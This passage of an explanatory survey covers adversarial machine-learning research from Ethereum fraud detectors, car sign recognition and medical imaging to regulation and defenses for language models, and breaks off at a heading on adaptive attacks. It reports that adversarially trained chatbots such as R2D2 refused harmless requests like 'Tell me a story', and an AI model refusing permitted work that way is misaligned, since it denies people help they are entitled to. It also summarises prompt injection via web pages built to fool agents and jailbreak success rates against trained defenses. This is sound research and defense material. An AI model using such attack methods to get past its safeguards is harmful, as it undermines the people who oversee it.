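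Frankart, Simonetto and colleagues studied systems that detect fraud on Ethereum, a blockchain. Earlier research usually let the attacker set the detector's inputs to any values, but a real fraudster can change them only by making valid transactions, which cost money. The researchers therefore used the detector's gradients to find a promising direction in which to move the inputs, then ran a gradient-free search to build transactions that moved them that way. Against one type of network, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time with two or three transactions, and its cost was negligible compared with the proceeds of the fraud. Another type resisted about 85% of attacks. A security reviewer would care about the attack's cost and its use of valid transactions at least as much as its success rate.

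Machine-learning and security conferences also organize reviewing differently. For its 2026 conference, ICLR had 18,054 reviewers, who wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each (ICLR, 2026). *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) reports 167 committee members and 3,629 reviews, about 22 per member. NDSS reviewers can also request revisions before deciding. They accepted every paper for which they requested minor revisions and 87.3% of those for which they requested major ones. The power to request revisions lets a small committee insist on a more realistic attack, and gives it more influence over the final version than a reviewer with four papers and a yes-or-no decision.

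### A conference for both

SaTML was an attempt to bring the security and machine-learning communities together. Nicolas Papernot's call for papers, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), went out in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. It listed three aims: to understand the vulnerabilities of machine-learning systems, to study their robustness, and to build a "unified, coherent scientific community" around trustworthy systems. Papernot chaired the first program committee with Patrick McDaniel, his former doctoral adviser. Papernot also served in both fields as an associate chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and an area chair of NeurIPS, according to *Keynote Announcement* (2023).

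The first call for papers from IEEE, the engineers' professional association that sponsors SaTML, listed attacks, defenses and verification alongside privacy, fairness and interpretability. It invited position papers and surveys as well as new results. Staff of the AI company Arthur, who presented a paper there, wrote in *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023) that many people from industry attended, including some from Nvidia and Intuit, and that their presence made the event feel more practical.

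SaTML met in Raleigh in February 2023, Toronto in 2024 and Copenhagen in 2025, according to dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The fourth conference was in Munich in March 2026. By then, according to SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the review process included early rejections and a two-week period for discussion and revision. This is closer to NDSS's process than to a single yes-or-no decision.

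SaTML has grown quickly. It had 40 papers in 2023, and the posters for accepted work in Munich were numbered 1 to 123. The poster count may include work other than full papers, but the proceedings also grew, from about 700 pages in 2023 to 1,026 in 2025 (Curran Associates' *2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025)). The programs don't list submissions, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated from them.

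### What real attackers do

The first proceedings, from IEEE (2023), include "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Giovanni Apruzzese and five colleagues. Four of the six worked in industry, at Meta, Norton Research Group and Robust Intelligence. Apruzzese and his colleagues argued from three real-world cases that people trying to get past a learned system mostly use simple tricks, and that companies have therefore not made defenses against gradient attacks a priority. For example, someone whose fake bank page gets blocked can crop the bank's logo and try again, which takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the model.

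Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2018, but they objected mainly to the limit on how much an image could change. Apruzzese and colleagues were more concerned that researchers state what an attack would cost a real attacker, and they also wanted researchers to work more closely with industry. DARPA's SABER program later adopted part of the proposal about cost by including time and money in its red team's score.

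Studies of what practitioners fear also give little prominence to tiny changes to images. For a paper at SaTML 2026, Rabieinejad Balagafsheh and colleagues interviewed 20 chief information security officers in Canada and brought them together for a day-long workshop. The officers ranked three dangers of generative AI as both likely and serious:

- staff leaking data through everyday use of AI assistants
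- prompts that steer an assistant into material it should not retrieve
- faked voices that impersonate someone in authority to commit urgent fraud

The officers in the study were best prepared for the stage before deployment, when they could review a product and classify its data. Few could monitor the prompts and tool calls of a system already in use. The study covered only generative AI, so it can't show how they would rank an attack on an image classifier, though it suggests where security budgets are likely to go.

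For a USENIX Security 2026 paper, Thompson and colleagues interviewed 12 American clinicians and surveyed 303 in the US, Britain and Canada. The clinicians thought that data breaches were the most likely failure and that manipulated values could be catastrophic, but they trusted their own expertise to recognize and ignore strange data. An adversarial change to a scan might be too small for a doctor to notice, but it would not fool a doctor who reads the scan personally. The danger therefore depends on how much of the reading the hospital leaves to software.

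### The case for worst-case tests

Past attacks mainly show what was easiest at the time. If cropping a logo works, attackers have no reason to try anything harder until the developer fixes that weakness. A worst-case test can find the next weakness before attackers need it.

The Ethereum study shows how the two approaches can work together. The researchers used gradients to find a cheap attack made of valid transactions. A fraudster might never compute a gradient, but could copy an attack that someone else had found without understanding how the detector works.

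Language models provide stronger evidence that attacks studied in academic research can also occur in the real world. Researchers had studied prompt injection for several years when two talks at a June 2026 meeting, listed by Stanford Security Lab, reported cases found in the wild. In one, Beliz Kaleli of the security company Palo Alto Networks described web pages designed to fool AI agents. The skill needed for a sophisticated attack is also becoming more common. AI agents could already break about a fifth of published image defenses in early 2025, so attackers' past behavior is a weak guide to what they will do next.

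For image classifiers, though, the practitioners have a valid objection that this reply does not address. An early warning is most useful if the developer can act on it, but the main remedy, adversarial training, still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. A company that expects no such attacks may reasonably leave the weakness unfixed. Worst-case tests are more useful for comparing defenses than for deciding whether a product needs one.

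### Forty papers in 2023, and one day in 2026

The table groups SaTML papers by title to show how the conference's subject has changed. Each paper counts once, and any paper about language models goes in the language-model row, even if it also concerns privacy or attacks. The first row includes papers on certificates and OOD detection, and some papers on classifiers in general.

| Main subject | 2023, all papers | 2026, opening day |
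|---|---|---|
| Robustness of image and general classifiers | 10 | 3 |
| Privacy, including removal of training data | 13 | 2 |
| Poisoned training data and backdoors | 4 | 0 |
| Language models | 0 | 6 |
| Other, such as fairness and fraud detection | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 21 |

The share of papers on classifier robustness fell from 25% to 14%, but that could easily be an accident of scheduling, because the Munich conference lasted three days and conferences tend to group papers on related subjects. If 14% of all 123 accepted items were on classifier robustness, there would be about 18, more than in 2023. Scheduling does not explain the rise of language models, because the first edition had no papers on them.

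This change probably came from what researchers chose to submit, since IEEE's 2026 call lists nearly the same subjects as the first one and does not mention language models. The competitions changed as well. In 2024, contestants in one competition tried to recognize triggers recovered from an ImageNet classifier. In 2026, one competition was about removing backdoors from language models (ACL's *Call for Participation*), and in another, contestants attacked and defended AI agents.

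Some of the same people worked on image robustness and later on language-model security. Edoardo Debenedetti was the first author of a 2023 SaTML paper on training robust vision transformers, and spoke at the June 2026 meeting about defending against prompt injection. Papernot gave a keynote there on computer worms that use AI agents to adapt, and Carlini and Tramèr were also keynote speakers. Almost none of the three-day program was about images.

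### The older security venues

Larger and older security venues show the same preference more strongly. The NDSS Symposium accepted 265 papers for 2026, and the first 59 in alphabetical order make a convenient sample. The table also has the first 14 papers on USENIX Security's list from its first 2026 deadline, and every paper from the 2025 edition of AISec:

| Venue | Papers sorted | About language models | Adversarial examples for image or general classifiers |
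|---|---|---|---|
| NDSS 2026 | 59 | 11 | 1 |
| USENIX Security 2026 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| AISec 2025 | 24 | 10 | 0 |

The NDSS figure leaves out five papers that use language models as a tool for other tasks, such as finding bugs in industrial controllers. The USENIX sample is too small for a reliable percentage. But across the 97 papers, 26 are about language models and one is about attacks on the older kind of classifier. That paper proposes a way to detect adversarial examples sent to commercial neural-network services.

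NDSS groups this work under one topic, "ML/AI/LLM Security", which was the most common among both accepted and rejected papers in 2025. NDSS submissions rose from 694 in 2024 to 1,311 that year. Because the topic covers image classifiers, malware detectors and chatbots, this growth isn't evidence that image research migrated.

Adversarial examples still appear at these conferences in other forms. One NDSS paper presents an attack on systems that detect malicious network traffic, and another presents a method meant to make the detection of disguised internet connections hard to evade. At SaTML 2026, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues identified five factors that make tests of Android malware detectors unreliable, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026). In a USENIX paper on stealing the prompts behind AI-generated pictures, the defense is to make adversarial changes to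 the picture. These changes gave only limited protection against thieves who adapted to them, much as earlier defenses had failed against adaptive attacks.

Of the three, AISec has the longest record on this subject. Its *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* still lists adversarial learning, spam and malware among its topics. The 2025 papers include an attack on speech recognition for ships' radio and a study of phishing emails, co-written by Apruzzese, that won best paper. Carlini and Wagner also returned to AISec, publishing a defense against prompt injection with three colleagues. Security researchers studied attacks on classifiers before deep image networks became the best-known target, and AISec continued to cover them after many researchers had moved on to other systems.

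### Too small to hold the field

The size of the conferences is also evidence against a migration. ICLR alone accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions in 2026. If only 1% of the accepted papers were about image robustness, that would be about 54 papers, more than the whole program of the first SaTML. The Munich conference accepted 123 items on all subjects, far fewer than the 2,806 preprints on adversarial examples that Waseda University listed in under a year.

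SaTML has given some image researchers a specialized place to publish, and it still accepts work on adversarial training, certificates and OOD detection. It is a modest addition to the machine-learning conferences. Image papers are very rare in the NDSS and USENIX Security samples, which suggests that image-robustness research did not move to security conferences. The machine-learning and security communities turned to language models at about the same time, and the security researchers who stayed with older kinds of classifier mostly work on malware, fraud and network traffic.

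## 2017 to 2026: driving, medical imaging and aviation

Security researchers have mostly stopped working on image classifiers, but carmakers, hospitals and aviation authorities still have to decide whether vision models are safe to use. They need to know things that leaderboards don't measure. A crash investigator wants to know how early a camera system warned the driver about glare, and a hospital wants to know whether a model that worked elsewhere will work on its own X-rays. Deliberate attacks are a smaller concern in these fields than the research literature suggests, although European law now explicitly mentions them.

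### Stickers against cars on sale

Eykholt and colleagues recorded the drive-by part of their stop-sign test with a smartphone camera mounted in a car, from about 250 feet away and at up to 20 mph. They took every tenth frame and cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classification. They had full access to the classifier when they designed the stickers. When they later cropped the pictures at random, the stickers still produced the intended speed-limit label in 70% of cases on one classifier and 60% on the other.

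A real car has to find the sign in the scene by itself, and an attacker usually can't see inside its software. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was an early reply to the sticker research. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs in ordinary driving, but a result from one car is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

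Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for NDSS 2025, tested four recent car models from leading US brands. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars, as follows:

1. They rebuilt three published sticker attacks, because none had public code.
2. They designed the stickers on two public sign detectors and hoped that the effect would carry over to the cars' unknown software.
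3. They drove each car toward the sign at 5 mph on an empty rooftop parking lot, on sunny afternoons, three times per combination.

An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign on its display when the driver needed it. One car recognized both kinds of sign and the other three recognized one kind each, which made five pairs of car and sign. Each attack therefore had ten tests, five with stickers from each detector:

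| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, original paper | Tests in which it fooled the car |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| A 2019 attack | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| A 2022 attack | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

In 28 of the 30 tests, the attack failed every time. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, it worked every time. The attack with the best published results performed worst in these tests, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

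This is reassuring about cars in general but not about the one that failed. Only two of the four cars recognized stop signs at all, and a printed sticker reliably hid the sign from one of those two. Wang and colleagues reported the failure to the manufacturer and, by agreement with the companies, did not name the car.

### A car that remembers signs

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. These three cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds.

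This memory changes what an attacker has to do. To hide a sign, the stickers must work at every moment when the car could detect it, because a single correct detection is enough. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, a fake has to work only once. Suppose that the car gets n independent chances to detect the sign and the attack works on each with probability p. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

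chance of planting a fake one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten frames, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time on single frames succeeds against the car only 35% of the time, while a fake sign that works on only 10% of frames succeeds 65% of the time. Real video frames are not independent, so the actual difference is smaller, but in the same direction. Wang and colleagues used similar reasoning to recalculate the success rates of some published hiding attacks. Rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the detector.

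This design therefore protects a car against hidden signs but makes it easier to fool with fake ones. A benchmark that averages success over frames would not show either effect.

Memory does not explain the 28 failures very well, though. Every attack failed on the one car without sign memory, and the car that two attacks fooled was one of the three that had it. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor. A simpler explanation for most of the failures is that stickers designed on a public detector often don't work on a different, unknown one.

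Their estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the US market is also generous. It counts every car that five brands sold in 2023, though the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands. They tested only in good light and at walking to jogging speeds, so the results don't cover signs at dusk.

### Glare, fog and a late warning

Crashes have already happened in poor visibility with no attacker involved. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four such crashes were reported. FSD steers and brakes using only cameras, and the driver is supposed to stay ready to take over. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine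 crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Investigators are also looking at six more recent crashes that may be related.

The alleged defect is in the software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired. Tesla developed this software when it began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. At 100 km/h a car travels about 28 meters a second, so even a correct warning one second before a crash is nearly useless.

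Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. According to the NHTSA document that closed the first stage of the case, Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of reading the camera sensors, eliminated glare.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla questions about the robustness of FSD (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also asked how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction such as fog after it comes into view, and how long after that the driver gets an alert. The agency requested a list of conditions that the system cannot recognize, and everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar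 Saves Us".

The case mostly excludes night driving. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear, and notes that headlights can handle ordinary darkness and wipers can handle ordinary rain.

No standard vision benchmark measures what NHTSA is asking about. ImageNet-C measures accuracy in simulated fog, and out-of-distribution benchmarks mostly measure whether a detector flags new kinds of object. As fog thickens around a car, the objects are familiar but the camera images of them get worse. The car should keep driving in a light haze, slow down as the haze thickens, and warn the driver while there is still time to react. A detector that flagged every slightly foggy image would be useless here, because drivers would learn to ignore it.

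Showing that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in the same conditions would require crash rates per mile, not just a count of nine crashes, and NHTSA has asked for mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. The count may be too low, because Tesla said limits in its data had kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

### What the car standards ask for

Such a crash can happen without any part of the car breaking, so ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, doesn't cover it well. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation. Under this standard, the developer identifies triggering conditions, such as a low sun behind a white truck, and judges how dangerous each one is. The developer then improves the system or restricts its use, tests it for dangerous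 situations that nobody had thought of, and keeps looking for new ones after the car is on sale.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), takes a similar approach to learned components. The developer has to turn the car's safety goals into requirements for the model, show that the data cover the conditions of use, and combine the test results into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

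Neither document sets a minimum score on a public benchmark. A developer could include robust accuracy in the safety argument, but would have to explain which real hazard it represents. Evidence about low sun or worn signs is much more obviously relevant. So is the 2026 finding by Mishra and colleagues that leading sign-recognition systems do much worse on video than on still images, since a car's cameras supply only video.

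### Pneumonia, or the hospital it came from

Hospitals faced a version of distribution shift before benchmarks such as Camelyon17 made it a standard research problem. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays. About 112,000 came from the US National Institutes of Health, 42,000 from Mount Sinai in New York and 4,000 from Indiana. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside hospital system than on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

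The networks could also identify with extremely high accuracy which hospital system, and even which department, an X-ray came from, and they adjusted their predictions accordingly. This improves a network's test results because some hospitals and departments have far more pneumonia patients than others.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Hospitals A and B each have 1,000 X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 300 of A's and 20 of B's. A detector ignores the lungs and gives every X-ray from A the same high score and every X-ray from B the same low score. Hospital A has 94% of the 320 sick patients but only 42% of the 1,680 healthy ones. The detector therefore has an AUROC of 76%, meaning that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one 76% of the time if ties count as half.

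This detector is no better than guessing when tested within either hospital alone or at a third hospital, C. Holding back some X-rays from A and B as a test set doesn't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works just as well on them. Adding more hospitals to the training data doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut if their rates of pneumonia differ.

The cues can come from the scanner, the hospital's image processing, or the patient's position. Staff often X-ray very sick patients in bed, from the front, while patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from behind. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained to ignore this difference. "Adversarial" here refers to a contest during training, rather than to attacked images, and the classifier learns through it not to reveal the position. The model did better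 on X-rays from an outside hospital than models trained ordinarily or with earlier methods for removing such cues.

That method needs someone to name the cue in advance and label it in the training data. A hospital that buys a model can't know every cue the model has learned, so it also needs to test the model on its own recent scans, with enough from each scanner and department to compare them.

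### Would anyone attack a scan?

Finlayson and Kohane (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argued that medicine might be unusually exposed to deliberate attacks. They fooled classifiers in three clinical fields, with and without access to the model's inner workings. Their more original argument was that doctors, companies and insurers all have financial reasons to want a particular diagnosis on record, and that some already commit fraud.

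Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to decide whether a skin lesion justifies surgery. A dishonest clinic could change the photograph slightly so that the classifier reports cancer. This is one of the few proposed attacks in which a tiny change makes sense. The clinic controls the digital file, so the change doesn't have to survive being printed or photographed, and the picture has to look genuine in case a human auditor opens it later. Most of the objections that Gilmer and colleagues raised in 2018 to attacks with tiny changes therefore don't apply here.

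But the clinic could more easily send a photograph of another patient's cancer, which would fool the auditor as well as the classifier. It would have reason to alter the pixels only if the insurer could check that the photograph showed the right patient and trusted the classifier enough to pay without asking a doctor. Finlayson and Kohane showed from incentives and vulnerabilities that such an attack is possible and might be profitable, but not that it is common.

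*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) examined how easily adversarial changes to medical images can be detected. A detector might stop a careless fraudster, but detectors for ordinary photographs have failed against attackers who knew about them. For now, a digital signature that proves where a scan came from seems a better defense than a more robust classifier, because it also stops someone from swapping in a different image.

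### A trial in place of a proof

The strongest evidence for a medical vision model comes from a clinical trial that involved no robustness certificate or adversarial test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reported a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did so without more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which screening may have missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI reduced the work of reading the images by 44%.

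A trial like this measures whether patients and doctors are better off with the system than without it, which no robustness test can do. The results reflect both the software's mistakes that radiologists catch and the mistakes radiologists make because they trust the software too much. The model may well be vulnerable to tiny pixel changes, but nobody was altering the images this way during the trial.

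The result applies to that system in Swedish screening. The findings of Zech and colleagues are a reason to check the system again before using it on other scanners or on a population with a different cancer rate. A trial also evaluates a particular version of the software during a limited period, and both the software and the hospital's equipment will change.

US rules are meant to deal with such changes. Since the end of 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future updates along with the device itself. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on these predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer should describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their risks and benefits. A manufacturer could, for example, get advance approval to retrain a model for a new type of scanner if the new version passes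 the agreed tests. It could then release the update without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers monitoring in more detail. It recommends that manufacturers plan how to detect a decline in performance after sale, for instance when patients or scanners change. It also lists adversarial inputs among the security threats to consider, along with poisoned data and stolen models. Most of the detail in these recommendations concerns data, testing and monitoring rather than attacks.

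### Why collision avoidance suits proofs

Aviation makes more use of formal proofs, at least in research. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It was designed around a table that gives the best advice for each possible encounter, but the table takes up about 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers:

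- the distance to the other aircraft
- its direction
- its heading
- its speed
- the drone's own speed

The output is a score for each of five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks in 2017 to test Reluplex, the early complete verifier. One property they checked was that the network never prefers "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. That situation corresponds to a range for each of the five inputs, and a verifier can cover the infinitely many encounters inside those ranges with a finite number of cases.

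Verification works for ACAS Xu partly because its networks are small, and partly because each input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can say exactly what the network should do. Nobody can do this for "every picture of a runway in fog", because no known formula picks out those pictures from all possible grids of pixels. Researchers use image verifiers to prove robustness within a small distance of a particular picture mainly because they can specify that property exactly. A proof about ACAS Xu is therefore closer to a real safety requirement than a proof about a CIFAR-10 image.

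Such a proof assumes that the sensors measured the other aircraft correctly, and it covers one piece of advice at a time instead of a whole encounter. Verifiers now handle networks like these well, so the harder problem in aviation is networks that process camera images, which could help a pilot find the runway or spot other aircraft.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has spent several years working out what evidence it would accept for learned systems. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers systems that assist a pilot or work with one. The applicant must first define the operating conditions, such as altitude, weather and types of runway. It must then show that the data cover those conditions, that the model performs as well on new data as on its training data, and that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. The aircraft also needs a way to detect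 when it has left the conditions for which the model was approved. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal for turning such guidance into detailed rules.

All three questions from vision research are in that list, including stability under small changes. But EASA ties each one to a stated set of operating conditions, which CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't have.

### What European law says about adversarial examples

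The EU's AI Act refers directly to adversarial examples in Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems, including many of those that serve as safety components of regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and suggests backup systems as one remedy. Paragraph 5 calls for measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

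The law therefore uses "robustness" mainly for problems without an attacker and puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, while machine-learning researchers use "robust accuracy" for accuracy under attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect the two vocabularies, partly to help the people writing technical standards. The law's article on robustness and cybersecurity gives no perturbation budget, list of attacks or minimum score. For a skin-cancer classifier whose output a doctor always checks, a manufacturer could reasonably argue that secure file transfer is a more appropriate measure than adversarial training.

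Article 15 is not yet in application for any high-risk system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules and changed which products they cover. The position now is:

| System | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists separately, in its Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
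| AI in cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery | Not directly; the rules for each industry are to include similar requirements |

The last row matters most for vision research, because the stop-sign attack has been the field's standard example since 2017. Article 15 will not apply directly to a car that misreads a stop sign, but the European Union expects the laws for each industry to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". For aviation, the amendment requires the authorities to take those requirements into account when writing rules for AI safety components.

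Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030. A hospital could therefore keep using an image classifier from 2027 for years without Article 15 ever applying to it.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, and were still developing the others, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. A manufacturer that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, so a standard on robustness will probably matter more in practice than the wording of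 Article 15.

The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. This may give vision researchers a new user for their tests, but probably not for the existing leaderboards. Whoever writes the standard for medical devices will have to decide whether an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 corresponds to anything that could happen to a scan.

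## 2023 to 2026: what language-model work took from vision robustness

Researchers tried methods from image-classifier robustness on chatbots. Adversarial training carried over most fully and now takes little compute, but models trained this way still fail against kinds of prompt that were not in their training. Smoothing can certify that an answer will withstand changes to a few words of the prompt. Adaptive testing fell out of use for a while, and some of the researchers who had broken image defenses had to argue for it again.

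### Adversarial training without real words

Adversarial training needs a new attack at every training step. Finding one for text takes a lot of compute, because tokens are discrete and following a gradient usually leads to a point between them.

R2D2, a method from early 2024, searched for real tokens anyway, which took about 2,570 runs of the network for each adversarial example. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the search. A language model begins by turning each token v into a list of numbers E(v), called its embedding. They let the attacker change those numbers instead of the words:

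attacked prompt = E(v₁) + δ₁, E(v₂) + δ₂, …, with each δᵢ no longer than ε

This method applies projected gradient descent (PGD) to embeddings instead of pixels. It used 20 runs per example, and training took 299 times less computation than R2D2. The altered embeddings usually match no real word, so nobody could type such an attack. Researchers hope that a model that resists every small change to the embeddings will also resist attacks written in real text.

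The training goal also had to change, because a chatbot has no single correct label. Developers train the model to make a refusal more likely and a particular harmful answer less likely. They also include ordinary conversations so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. R2D2 had learned to refuse some harmless requests. The harmful requests in its training set were all phrased as commands, and it learned to refuse commands, including "Tell me a story". It was much more willing to answer harmful requests that were phrased more politely.

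In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues attacked the model's activations during training. Activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and the attack changed them at four points spread through the network. They expected this to work better than attacking the input because deeper layers represent more abstract features. On Llama3-8B, a small open model, the most successful of six attacks got harmful answers 49% of the time before training and 7% after. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

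Later tests were much less favorable. *MixAT* (2025) counted a harmful request as broken if at least one of several attacks worked. By that measure attackers broke 40% of requests on the released model, and 67.5% on a version retrained from the public code. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, then tested Llama3-8B with a newer attack that uses a diffusion model to write natural-sounding prompts:

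| Training | Token search succeeds | Diffusion-written prompts succeed | At least one of five attacks succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Changes to embeddings | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Changes to activations | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| New method | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

The older training still worked against the older attack but failed on ordinary-looking prompts unlike those in the training set. Hu and colleagues say adversarial training can fail because the attack on each training prompt is too weak or because the prompts are too few and too similar. Most researchers had worked on the first problem. Two of the team, Stephan Günnemann and Leo Schwinn, had also worked on the 2024 embedding method, so the 88% figure partly corrects their own earlier result.

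Their remedy also comes from image research. Zekai Wang and colleagues had added images from a diffusion model to CIFAR-10, and the new method does the same with prompts. In a separate experiment, raising the number of generated prompts per harmful request from one to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. When the method used generated prompts without also changing the embeddings, another attack still succeeded 88% of the time.

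The 36% is probably optimistic, because the strongest attack in the test generates prompts by the same method that produced the training data, and nobody designed an attack for this defense. The last column of the table covers harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. All three trained models refused more than half of them, which is the counterpart of lost clean accuracy in image classifiers.

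Image researchers also knew that training against one kind of change may not help with another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found the same in models that rank or score text. Training on swapped words often did little against inserted passages. The result was better for reward models, which score a stronger model's behavior during training. Training them on inserted passages also protected them well against swapped words. This is directly relevant to FAR.AI's concern about such models.

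*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a proof, for a simplified kind of model, of why learning to resist changes to embeddings also helps a model resist attacks written in real text.

### Voting over altered prompts

Eric Wong, who had asked in 2023 whether core image research was saturated, co-wrote a defense called SmoothLLM that same year. It borrows the idea of randomized smoothing for chatbots. A more recent method goes further and computes a certificate. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, process a text as follows:

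1. A language model picks out the most important words and drops the rest.
2. A program makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text and replaces a random share of the words in each with similar ones.
3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. The language model answers each remaining copy, and the most common answer wins.

The certificate gives a number of words where an image certificate gives a distance. Suppose that the text has n words, that each copy keeps s of them at random, and that an attacker has replaced d. The attacker's words can affect a copy only if it keeps at least one of them, and the chance of that is

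Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. If there are only two possible answers, the winner is safe when its share of the vote is above 0.5 + Δ. (CluCERT multiplies Δ by a stability factor between 0 and 1; this example uses 1, the most cautious value.)

If each copy of a 20-word text keeps six words, Δ is 0.30 for one replaced word, so a vote share above 80% is enough. For two replaced words, Δ is 0.52, and the required share would be above 102%, which is impossible. Keeping only two words per copy could certify up to five replacements, but the model would then have to answer from a text with nine out of ten words changed. Smoothing an image involves the same trade-off.

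With ChatGPT-3.5 as the model, the average certificate covered 1.58 replaced words in sentiment classification, 3.51 in news items and 1.16 in math word problems, compared with 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92 for the best earlier method tested. The statistical error rate was 5% per text, while Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1% for images.

Even these figures may overstate the robustness. The certificate applies to the shortened text, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes which words are kept. The proof also assumes that two texts with the same kept words produce identical copies. But the program chooses synonyms for the words it removes, so a word the attacker swaps in could change the copies even if the program removes that word.

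Even a flawless certificate of this type would cover only the replacement of a few words in a text of fixed length, while someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can write a completely different prompt. The vote also needs short answers that a program can count, such as a label or a number. Smoothing therefore suits a language model that sorts news or filters spam better than one that holds a conversation.

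### Adaptive attacks again

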